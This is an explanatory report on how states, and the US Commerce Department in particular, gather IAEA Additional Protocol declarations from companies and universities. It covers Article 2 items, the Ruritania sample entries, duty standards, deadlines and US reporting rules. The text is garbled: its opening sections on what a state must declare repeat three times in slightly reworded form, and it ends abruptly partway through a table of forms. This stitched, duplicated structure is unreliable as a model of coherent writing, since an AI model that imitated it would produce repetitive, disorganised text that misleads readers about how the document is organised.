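# How States Collect Additional Protocol Declarations from Companies and Universities

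## What a state must declare, and why it has to ask private bodies

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. The state promises to tell the IAEA about its nuclear-related research, manufacturing, mining and trade, and to let inspectors visit the places involved. Companies and universities that no nuclear regulator supervises do much of this work, so the government usually has to ask them for the information it must declare.

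The protocol supplements an older, narrower safeguards agreement rooted in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, as US Secretary of State Colin Powell's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains. Under these safeguards, the state keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and inspectors check the accounts against the material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements, which require little of anyone outside the nuclear industry. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) notes that states generally have to submit only information about activities they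 already regulate heavily.

In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while its safeguards agreement was in force. IAEA member states concluded that inspectors needed stronger ways to find what a state had not declared, and in May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol. By the end of 2018, 133 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements had brought a protocol into force, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Protocols for countries with full NPT safeguards must include every measure in the model. Nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept, and the United States accepted the whole text but added a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance.

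A state submits a declaration to the IAEA, while a company or university files a report with its own government. Officials often call both "declarations", which obscures the step that causes most of the work.

### What goes into a declaration

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists what a state must declare. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample entries for an invented country, Ruritania, to show states how to fill in their declarations. The samples give a fair idea of who would hold the information in a real industrial country.

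The list opens with research that involves no nuclear material. This looks like an odd thing for a nuclear inspectorate to want, but engineers can bring a gas centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it, and material accounts would show nothing. Article 2.a.(i) therefore asks for a general description and the location of research that the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that somebody carries out on its behalf, including research abroad. The research must concern the development of a process or system in one of seven areas:

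- conversion of nuclear material
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which sustain a chain reaction for experiments
- reprocessing of spent fuel
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233

A state does not have to declare theoretical or basic research, or work on medical, agricultural and hydrological applications, industrial radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, or improved maintenance.

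Deciding which research to declare takes judgment. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research, if it succeeded, would have a direct application, and whether that application relates to developing one of the listed processes. Measuring chemical reaction rates to design a reprocessing method meets both criteria, but similar chemistry aimed at recovering a medical isotope doesn't meet the second. Computer simulations and most safety research must be declared. A device for checking the condition of coolant pipes need not be, because it counts as maintenance.

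In one Ruritanian entry, a ministry and a consortium of private utilities sponsor a university department that is writing software to calculate how reactor fuel burns up. The ministry knows it gave money, but only the department can say what the project is doing this year, in which building, and whether it has been extended.

Article 2.a.(iii) requires the state to describe every building on a site and attach a map, so that inspectors can judge whether anyone is hiding undeclared work among the staff and equipment of a declared plant. A site is the area the state marks out around a nuclear facility (or around certain smaller places that hold nuclear material), together with nearby installations that provide or use essential services. The declaration for Ruritania's research centre has 26 entries, including ones for a cafeteria, a visitor centre and four security gates. A licensed operator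 holds most of the facts, but one building houses a private maker of centrifuge parts, and another body leases about a third of the space. The IAEA advises that ownership should not decide whether a building belongs to the site, so the operator has to question its tenants.

The protocol uses "location" for almost any place, but US officials use it more narrowly. Under the NRC's question-and-answer page *Additional Protocol*, a facility that has submitted a design information questionnaire to the IAEA is a site, and every other reporting place is a location.

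Article 2.a.(iv) covers manufacturing. Annex I of the protocol lists fifteen activities, from making centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite to building hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive objects by remote control. According to *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2022), the list is meant to cover the chokepoints of the fuel cycle. The state describes the scale of operations at each location. It does not have to declare capability alone, so it can leave out a firm that could make rotor tubes but makes none.

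An unlicensed company is most likely to be the only source of information here. Ruritania's Specialty Metals Co. can produce about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and runs at roughly 60% of that capacity. All but about 10 tonnes of its output goes to non-nuclear customers, so such a firm may not think of itself as part of the nuclear industry. The state must still declare the manufacturing, because the graphite's purity and density bring it under Annex I regardless of who buys it.

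Mines are easier to find. Under Article 2.a.(v), the state declares the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of uranium mines and of the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, plus total national production. It reports a single mine's output only if the IAEA asks. Mining companies hold these figures, but a state's list occasionally includes an unexpected site, such as the Ruritanian phosphate plant that yields a tonne of uranium a year as a by-product.

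Article 2.a.(vi) covers source material, here meaning uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The state must declare each location that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium, and say what the material is for. In Ruritania the holders include makers of paint and ceramics. The state must also declare the total held at smaller locations with more than one tonne each, if that total exceeds ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium. To work out the total, the government has to ask everyone who holds more than one tonne, so its own reporting threshold must be well below the treaty's threshold for individual locations. The state must also declare large exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes, but not material already in its final non-nuclear form.

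Articles 2.a.(vii) and (viii) cover material that is no longer under ordinary safeguards. The first concerns exempted material, such as 12.5 tonnes of depleted uranium at a Ruritanian casting company that makes radiation shielding, or 35 grams of high enriched uranium at the university. The second concerns intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 after safeguards on it have ended. The state should already have a file, since exemption happens at its own request, but it has to ask the foundry, the laboratory or the waste operator whether the material is still at the recorded location.

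Under Article 2.a.(ix), the state declares each export of items in Annex II, a long list of specialised equipment and non-nuclear material. It reports what was exported, how much, when it left and where the buyer intends to use it. For imports, the state only confirms particular transactions when the IAEA asks. This clause was muddled in the 1997 printing, and a correction sheet, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), made clear that the importer confirms what another state has said about its exports. An export-licensing office will probably know that it approved a sale, but it is the exporter who knows whether the goods were shipped.

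That leaves the ten-year plans for the fuel cycle in Article 2.a.(x), which the state declares once the appropriate authorities have approved them. A ministry can write this part from its own files. Early drafts reached further, but as Rosenthal and colleagues recount, the IAEA Secretariat took private-sector plans out in its third draft and they never came back. (Article 2.a.(ii), which I have passed over, is a slot for extra operating data from nuclear plants, such as crane movement records, if the IAEA and the state agree on it.)

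## What a state must declare, and why it has to ask private bodies

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. The state promises to tell the IAEA about its nuclear-related research, manufacturing, mining and trade, and to let inspectors visit the places concerned. Much of this work goes on in companies and universities that no nuclear regulator supervises, so a government usually has to ask them for the information it must declare.

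The protocol supplements an older, narrower agreement that stems from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, as Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, wrote in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). Under these safeguards, the state keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and inspectors check the accounts against the material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements, which require little from anyone outside the nuclear industry. States generally have to submit only information about activities they already regulate heavily, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal,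 Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a Brookhaven National Laboratory history.

In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while under a safeguards agreement. IAEA member states concluded that inspectors needed stronger means of finding what a state had not declared, and in May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol. By the end of 2018, 133 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements had brought a protocol into force, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. A country with full NPT safeguards that concludes a protocol must accept every measure in the model. Nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept, and the United States accepted the whole text but added a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance.

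A state submits a declaration to the IAEA, while a company or university files a report with its own government. Officials sometimes call both "declarations", which obscures the domestic reporting step this report covers.

### What goes into a declaration

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists what a state must declare. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample entries for an invented country, Ruritania, to show states how to fill in their declarations. These entries give a fair idea of who would hold the information in a real industrial country.

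The list opens with research that involves no nuclear material. This looks like an odd thing for a nuclear inspectorate to want, but engineers can bring a gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it, and material accounts would show nothing. Article 2.a.(i) therefore asks for a general description and the location of research that the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that somebody carries out on its behalf, including research abroad. The research must concern the development of a process or system in one of seven areas:

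- conversion of nuclear material
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which sustain a chain reaction for experiments
- reprocessing of spent fuel
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233

A state does not have to declare theoretical or basic research, or work on medical, agricultural and hydrological applications, industrial radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, or improved maintenance.

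Deciding which research counts takes judgment. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application bears on developing one of the listed processes. Measuring chemical reaction rates to design a reprocessing method meets both criteria, but similar chemistry aimed at recovering a medical isotope does not meet the second. Computer simulations can count, and so does research on operating these processes safely. A device for checking the condition of coolant pipes does not count because it is maintenance.

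In one Ruritanian entry, a ministry and a consortium of private utilities sponsor a university department that is writing software to calculate how reactor fuel burns up. The ministry knows that it funded the project, but the state has to ask the department what the project is doing this year, in which building, and whether it is running late.

Article 2.a.(iii) covers buildings on sites. A site is the area the state marks out around a nuclear facility, or around certain smaller places that hold nuclear material, together with co-located installations that provide or use essential services. The state must describe every building on the site and attach a map, which helps inspectors judge whether anyone is hiding undeclared work among the staff and equipment of a declared plant. Ruritania's research centre takes 26 entries, including a cafeteria, a visitor centre and four security gates. A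 licensed operator knows most of these facts but has to ask its neighbours for the rest, because the IAEA advises that ownership should not decide whether a building belongs to the site. One building, for example, houses both a private maker of centrifuge parts and a government laboratory that leases about a third of the space.

The protocol text uses "location" for almost any place, but US officials use it more narrowly. According to the NRC's question-and-answer page *Additional Protocol*, a facility that has submitted a design information questionnaire to the IAEA is a site, and every other place that reports is a location.

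Article 2.a.(iv) covers the fifteen manufacturing and construction activities listed in Annex I of the protocol. They include making centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive objects by remote control. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes the list as targeting chokepoints along the fuel cycle. The state describes the scale of operations at each location. It declares only activities that are taking place, so it leaves out a firm that could make rotor tubes but does not.

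An unlicensed company may well be the state's only source for this information. Ruritania's Specialty Metals Co. can produce about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and runs at roughly 60% of that capacity. All but about 10 tonnes of its output goes to non-nuclear uses, so a firm like this may not think of itself as part of the nuclear industry. The state must still declare its production, because the graphite's purity and density bring it under Annex I, whoever buys it.

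Mines are easier to find. Article 2.a.(v) requires the state to declare the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of uranium mines and of the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, plus total national production. The state reports the output of a single mine only if the IAEA asks for it. Mining companies hold these figures, though the list can include less obvious sites. The Ruritanian list includes a phosphate plant that can yield a tonne of uranium a year as a by-product.

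Article 2.a.(vi) covers source material, here meaning uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The state must declare each location that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium, and give the intended use. In Ruritania the holders include makers of paint and ceramics. The state must also add up the stocks at all other locations that each hold more than one tonne, and declare the total if it exceeds ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium. A government cannot know whether the total has passed ten tonnes unless it asks everyone who holds more than one, so it has to set its own reporting threshold well below the treaty's figure for a single location. The state must declare large exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes too, but not material already in its final non-nuclear form.

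Articles 2.a.(vii) and (viii) cover material no longer under ordinary safeguards. The first concerns exempted material, such as 12.5 tonnes of depleted uranium at a Ruritanian casting company that makes radiation shielding, or 35 grams of high enriched uranium at the university. The second concerns intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 after safeguards on it have ended. The state should have a file, since exemption happens at its own request, but it has to ask the foundry, the laboratory or the waste operator whether the material is still at the recorded location.

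Under Article 2.a.(ix), a state must declare each export of the specialised equipment and non-nuclear material listed in Annex II, stating what was exported, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. An importing state has to confirm particular transactions only when the IAEA asks. The 1997 printing muddled this clause, and a correction sheet, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), made clear that the importing state confirms what another state has said about its exports. An export-licensing office will probably know that it approved a sale, but it may have to ask the exporter whether the goods were shipped.

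The ten-year fuel cycle plans in Article 2.a.(x) are the only part of the declaration that a ministry can write from its own files, because the duty applies only to plans that the appropriate authorities have approved. Early drafts also covered private-sector plans, but Rosenthal and colleagues recount that the IAEA Secretariat removed these in its third draft and no later draft restored them. Article 2.a.(ii) covers extra operating data from licensed nuclear plants, such as crane movement records, if the IAEA and the state agree on it.

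### Two standards of duty

The state "shall provide" all the information listed in Article 2.a, but it "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide the two kinds listed in Article 2.b. The first concerns research that involves no nuclear material, has no link to the state, and is specifically about enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of the waste described above. The second concerns activity near a site, if the IAEA thinks the activity may be functionally related to the site and asks about it.

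The state has an unqualified duty to provide information about the graphite maker, the paint factory and the mining company, even though all three are private. Being private is therefore not enough for the softer standard to apply.

Research got different treatment because several governments said they could not promise information about it. Rosenthal and colleagues trace the argument through the drafts. Germany pointed out in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear research, and that most of this research needed no registration or licence. Japan added in June 1996 that states could not usually obtain such information from the private sector or guarantee that it was correct. Some governments wanted to go much further and subject the whole reporting duty to national law, but the Secretariat replied that this would let each state nullify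 the protocol through its own laws. In October 1996 the United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the softer clause. The chairman moved it anyway in his next draft, and in January 1997 nobody objected to the move. Mexico did object that the phrase "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and likely to open loopholes. The chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it implied a very serious effort.

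On the most natural reading, the two standards differ in whether a state is at fault when it tries to get information and fails. If a graphite maker refuses to answer, the state has failed in its duty however hard it tried, so it needs a legal power to compel the answer. If a privately funded enrichment laboratory escapes notice, the state can defend itself, but only by showing that it looked. The negotiators did not settle how much looking is enough, or whether letters to universities would be enough where a government has no power to demand a reply.

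In practice I doubt that the difference saves a government much work.

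## What a state must declare, and why it has to ask private bodies

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks whether countries use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. The state promises to tell the IAEA about its nuclear-related research, manufacturing, mining and trade, and to let inspectors visit the places concerned. Much of this work happens in companies and universities that no nuclear regulator supervises, so the government usually has to ask them for the information.

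The protocol supplements an older, narrower agreement rooted in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, as Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, set out in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). Under these safeguards, the state keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements. These agreements require little from anyone outside the nuclear industry. States generally have to submit only information about activities that they already regulate heavily, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*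 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

In 1991 Iraq was found to have a secret nuclear weapons programme despite having a safeguards agreement in force. IAEA member states concluded that the agency needed better ways to find what a state had not declared, and in May 1997 its Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors and nuclear materials, reports on its page *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that 133 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements had brought a protocol into force by the end of 2018. A country with full NPT safeguards that concludes a protocol adopts every measure in the model. Nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to adopt, and the United States accepted the whole text but added a right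 to withhold activities of direct national security significance.

Companies and universities file reports with their own government, which submits a declaration to the IAEA. Officials sometimes use "declaration" for both, which obscures the step in which the government collects information from private bodies.

### What goes into a declaration

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists what a state must declare. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample entries for an invented country, Ruritania, to show states how to fill in their declarations. These entries give a fair idea of who would hold the information in a real industrial country.

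The list opens with research that involves no nuclear material. This looks like an odd thing for a nuclear inspectorate to want, but engineers can bring a gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it, and material accounts would show nothing. Article 2.a.(i) therefore asks for a general description and the location of research that the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that somebody carries out on its behalf, including research abroad. The research must concern the development of a process or system in one of seven areas:

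- conversion of nuclear material
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which sustain a chain reaction for experiments
- reprocessing of spent fuel
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233

A state does not have to declare theoretical or basic research, or work on medical, agricultural and hydrological applications, industrial radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, or improved maintenance.

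Drawing the boundary takes judgment, and the IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded and whether that application bears on developing one of the listed processes. Measuring chemical reaction rates to design a reprocessing method meets both criteria, but similar chemistry aimed at recovering a medical isotope does not meet the second. Computer simulations can count, and so does research on operating these processes safely. A device for checking the condition of coolant pipes does not count because it is maintenance.

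In one Ruritanian entry, a ministry and a consortium of private utilities sponsor a university department that is writing software to calculate how reactor fuel burns up. The ministry knows that it gave money, but it has to ask the department what the project is doing this year, in which building, and whether it is running late.

Article 2.a.(iii) requires the state to describe every building on a site and attach a map, which helps inspectors judge whether anyone is hiding undeclared work among the staff and equipment of a declared plant. A site is the area the state marks out around a nuclear facility (or around certain smaller places that hold nuclear material), together with co-located installations that provide or use essential services. The declaration for Ruritania's research centre has 26 entries, including a cafeteria, a visitor centre and four security gates. A licensed operator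 holds most of these facts but has to ask its neighbours for the rest. One building, for example, houses both a private maker of centrifuge parts and a government laboratory that leases about a third of the space, and the IAEA advises that ownership should not decide whether a building belongs to the site.

The protocol text uses "location" for almost any place, but US officials use it more narrowly. NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a page of questions and answers, defines a site as a facility that has submitted a design information questionnaire to the IAEA, and a location as any other reporting place.

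Article 2.a.(iv) covers manufacturing. Annex I of the protocol lists fifteen activities, from making centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite to building hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive objects by remote control. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes the list as targeting chokepoints along the fuel cycle. The state describes the scale of operations at each location. It declares only actual activity, so it leaves out a firm that could make rotor tubes but makes none.

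An unlicensed company may well be the only source of information on nuclear-grade graphite production. Ruritania's Specialty Metals Co. can produce about 1,000 tonnes a year and runs at roughly 60% of that capacity, with all but about 10 tonnes of its output going to non-nuclear uses. A firm like that may not think of itself as part of the nuclear industry. The state must still declare its production, because the graphite's purity and density bring it under Annex I, whoever buys it.

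Mines are easier to find. Under Article 2.a.(v), the state declares the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of uranium mines and of plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, plus total national production. It reports a single mine's output only if the IAEA asks for it. Mining companies usually hold these figures, but the Ruritanian list also includes a phosphate plant that can yield a tonne of uranium a year as a by-product.

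Article 2.a.(vi) covers source material, which here means uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The state must declare each location that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium, along with the intended use. In Ruritania the holders include makers of paint and ceramics. The state must also declare the combined total held at all other locations with more than one tonne each, if that total exceeds ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium. A government can only know whether the total exceeds these limits by asking everyone who holds more than one tonne, so it must set its own reporting threshold well below the treaty's figure for a single location. The state must also declare large exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes, but not material already in its final non-nuclear form.

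Articles 2.a.(vii) and (viii) cover material that is no longer under ordinary safeguards. The first concerns exempted material, such as 12.5 tonnes of depleted uranium at a Ruritanian casting company that makes radiation shielding, or 35 grams of high enriched uranium at the university. The second concerns intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 on which safeguards have ended. The state should already have a file, since exemption happens at its own request, but it has to ask the foundry, laboratory or waste operator whether the material is still at the location on file.

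Article 2.a.(ix) covers trade in the items on Annex II, a long list of specialised equipment and non-nuclear material. The state declares the item, quantity and date of each export, and where the buyer intends to use it. An importing state confirms particular transactions only when the IAEA asks. The 1997 printing worded this clause confusingly. A correction sheet, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), clarified that the importing state confirms what another state has said about its exports. An export-licensing office will probably know that it approved a sale, but it may have to ask the exporter whether the goods were shipped.

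The ten-year fuel cycle plans in Article 2.a.(x) are the one part that a ministry can write from its own files, because the state must declare only plans that the appropriate authorities have approved. Early drafts also covered private-sector plans, but Rosenthal and colleagues recount that the IAEA Secretariat removed these in its third draft and they were never restored. Article 2.a.(ii) covers extra operating data from nuclear plants, such as crane movement records, if the IAEA and the state agree on it.

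### Two standards of duty

The state "shall provide" all the information listed in Article 2.a, but "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide the information listed in Article 2.b. Article 2.b covers only two kinds of information. The first is about research that involves no nuclear material, has no link to the state, and specifically concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of the waste described above. The second is about activity near a site that the IAEA asks about because it thinks the activity may be functionally related to the site.

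The state has an unqualified duty to provide information about the graphite maker, the paint factory and the mining company, even though all three are private. The softer standard therefore does not apply to a body just because it is private.

Research got different treatment because several governments said they could not promise to report it. Rosenthal and colleagues trace the argument through the drafts. In December 1995, Germany pointed out that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear work, most of which required no registration or licence. Japan added in June 1996 that states could not usually obtain such information from the private sector or guarantee that it was correct. Some governments wanted to go much further and make the whole reporting duty subject to national law, but the Secretariat replied that this would leave each state free to neutralize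 the protocol. In October 1996, the United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the softer clause. The chairman moved it anyway in his next draft, and in January 1997 nobody objected to the move itself, though Mexico objected to the phrase "every reasonable effort" as imprecise and likely to create loopholes. The chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it implied a very serious effort.

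On the most natural reading, the two standards differ in whether effort excuses a failure. If a graphite maker refuses to answer, the state has failed in its duty however hard it tried, so it needs a legal power to compel the answer. But if a privately funded enrichment laboratory escapes notice, the state can defend itself by showing that it looked, though it would struggle to defend never having looked. The negotiators did not settle how much looking is enough, or whether letters to universities would be enough where a government has no power to demand a reply.

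The softer standard probably saves a government less work than it seems to, because officials have to ask who pays for a project and who controls it before they can tell which standard applies. The IAEA concedes that the line is sometimes hard to draw. One Ruritanian enrichment study is privately funded but takes place in a government laboratory, so it falls under the strict duty. In the United States, reporting covers both publicly and privately funded research, according to *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), a bulletin from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that collects the reports.

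Some private research meets neither standard. The declaration leaves out a company that works on reactor design, reactor fuel or uranium conversion without nuclear material or any link to the state. This gap may be narrower than it looks, because the IAEA counts licensing as state involvement.

### The timetable

Article 3 sets the dates.

| Information | Duty | First due | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
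| State-linked research, buildings on sites, Annex I manufacturing, mines, stocks of source material, exempted material, ten-year plans | Shall provide | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force | By 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | Every reasonable effort | Within 180 days of entry into force | By 15 May each year |
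| Exports and imports of source material for non-nuclear use | Shall provide | By 15 May, for the previous calendar year | Yearly |
| Exports of Annex II equipment and material | Shall provide | Within 60 days of the end of the quarter | Every quarter |
| Waste no longer under safeguards | Shall provide | 180 days before further processing | Changes of location by 15 May each year |
| Confirmation of an import | Shall provide | Within 60 days of an IAEA request | On request |
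| Activities near a site | Every reasonable effort | In a timely fashion after an IAEA request | On request |

If nothing has changed in a year, the state must declare that too. To find out whether anything has changed at a graphite works, it must either ask the firm again or require it to report changes. National deadlines also have to fall well before the IAEA's to leave time for compiling and checking. US companies, for instance, file their annual updates by 31 January.

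### Why domestic law has to follow

The 180 days start when the protocol enters into force, which is late to begin drafting a statute. A treaty of this kind binds the state, but Specialty Metals Co. has no agreement with the IAEA and does not have to answer it. Existing regulations may not let the state demand the information either. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the negotiating committee accepted Germany's point that industrial safety regulations, for example, did not give governments enough authority to obtain it.

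The state also needs a law that already obliges private owners to admit inspectors, because it could not otherwise arrange IAEA visits at a day's notice. These short-notice visits, which the protocol terms complementary access, are made to check a declaration or resolve a question about it. The IAEA may not verify declarations mechanically or systematically. It can visit sites, mines and holders of source material selectively, to assure itself that there is no undeclared activity, and it can visit research and manufacturing locations outside sites to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Notice is normally at least 24 hours, but can be two hours or less on a site where inspectors are already at work. If the state cannot get inspectors into a private laboratory or factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The state may also ask for managed access,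 meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see.

During the negotiations, the Secretariat stated two principles. A state that enters an international agreement undertakes to bring its own law into line with it, and it cannot use that law to excuse non-compliance. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that states must enact whatever legislation they need to supply the information. The authority responsible for requesting it can vary. Under the protocol for states of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), published by the IAEA, each state is responsible for some Article 2 items, the Community for others, and both for the rest. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998. Powell wrote in 2002 that the administration intended to have the regulations in place before the protocol took effect. The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009.

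## How the US Commerce Department collects reports

The United States took ten and a half years to bring the protocol into force after signing it, and spent most of that time on domestic law. Senator Lugar (2004), who brought the protocol to the floor for the Foreign Relations Committee, said that President Bush submitted it to the Senate only in May 2002, and that the State Department sent Congress a draft implementing law in November 2003. The committee voted 19 to 0 for ratification on 4 March 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, and the full Senate consented on 31 March.

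The Senate's vote put no company under a duty to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), the draft rules that BIS published for comment that July, list five conditions for entry into force:

- ratification with the Senate's consent
- an implementing statute
- an executive order
- regulations from the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and from the NRC
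- a presidential certification about conditions the Senate had attached to protect national security

The Additional Protocol Implementation Act became law on 18 December 2006, more than two and a half years after the Senate's vote. On 4 February 2008, the President signed Executive Order 13458, which gave the Commerce Department the power to write regulations under the Act and divided the work of collection. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, a 2023 paper that justifies the reporting forms to the White House budget office, Commerce collects from the commercial nuclear industry and other private persons, and the NRC collects from those it licenses. A presidential directive issued the same day as the order also told Commerce to combine every agency's information into one US declaration.

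Commerce published its final regulations on 31 October 2008, as parts 781 to 786 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These created the duty to report, so an American counterpart of Ruritania's graphite maker now had to report to BIS under part 783. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) amended the NRC's own rules. It was published on 23 December, two weeks before the protocol took effect.

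Companies had to send their first reports to BIS by 1 December 2008, only a month after the final regulations came out. The government's first declaration was due in early July 2009, 180 days after the protocol entered into force, so BIS had about seven months to prepare the companies' reports for submission to the IAEA.

### Who reports to whom

The Commerce regulations apply to all persons and locations in the United States, with exceptions for some government-regulated and government-run locations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Additional Protocol Regulations (APR)* defines a person broadly to include individuals, companies, universities, state governments and foreign governments with a presence in the country. The regulations exclude locations that the NRC regulates. They also exclude locations of the Department of Energy, the Department of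 Defense, the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), because each of these agencies is responsible for its own.

Where the work happens determines which agency receives the report. A chemistry department with an Energy Department grant reports to BIS because its laboratory is on a campus, not at an Energy Department location. A national laboratory that a contractor runs for the Energy Department counts as a government location, so it reports its research through that department. A start-up that leases a building owned by the department reports to BIS if it decides for itself what to do there.

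The NRC exception also covers companies that hold a licence from an "Agreement State", a US state that has taken over part of the NRC's regulatory work by agreement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2008), the NRC handles activities inside a "controlled" or "restricted" area, terms from its radiation-protection rules for zones where a licensee can limit entry. BIS handles activities outside that area or extending beyond it. A fuel manufacturer with a separate machine shop across town could therefore have to file reports under both sets of rules.

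BIS receives both kinds of report. The NRC sets the requirements for its licensees in its own part of the Code, chiefly eCFR's *§ 75.6 Reporting requirements for facilities, locations, and nuclear material outside facilities* and, for exports, eCFR's *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements*. (The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online version of the Code.) But under an agreement between the two agencies, BIS wrote the forms and handbooks for everyone, and NRC licensees send their completed forms to BIS.

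Most of the forms come from licensees under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules. *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2021), a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to amend its rules, lists about 308 forms for activities in 2019: about 115 from locations under BIS rules, 85 from locations under NRC rules and 108 from NRC-regulated sites. The forms came from roughly 100 organisations. In 2008, BIS had expected 129 organisations to report each year.

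The Commerce Department uses two series of forms, numbered for locations and lettered for sites. "Site" has a narrow meaning in this system. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States offers the IAEA a list of eligible civil facilities, and the IAEA selects which ones to safeguard. The first list, in 1980, had over 200 facilities, and by 2008 the IAEA had selected about eighteen. Only reports for the sites of selected facilities have to describe every building.

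| Subject | Protocol article | Location form | Site form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | None | AP-1 | AP-A |
| Contact details | None | AP-2 | AP-B |
| Buildings | 2.a.(iii) | None | AP-C |
| Research with US government involvement | 2.a.(i) | AP-3 | AP-D |
| Research without US government involvement | 2.b.(i) | AP-4 | AP-E |
| Manufacturing, assembly and construction | 2.a.(iv) | AP-5 | AP-F |
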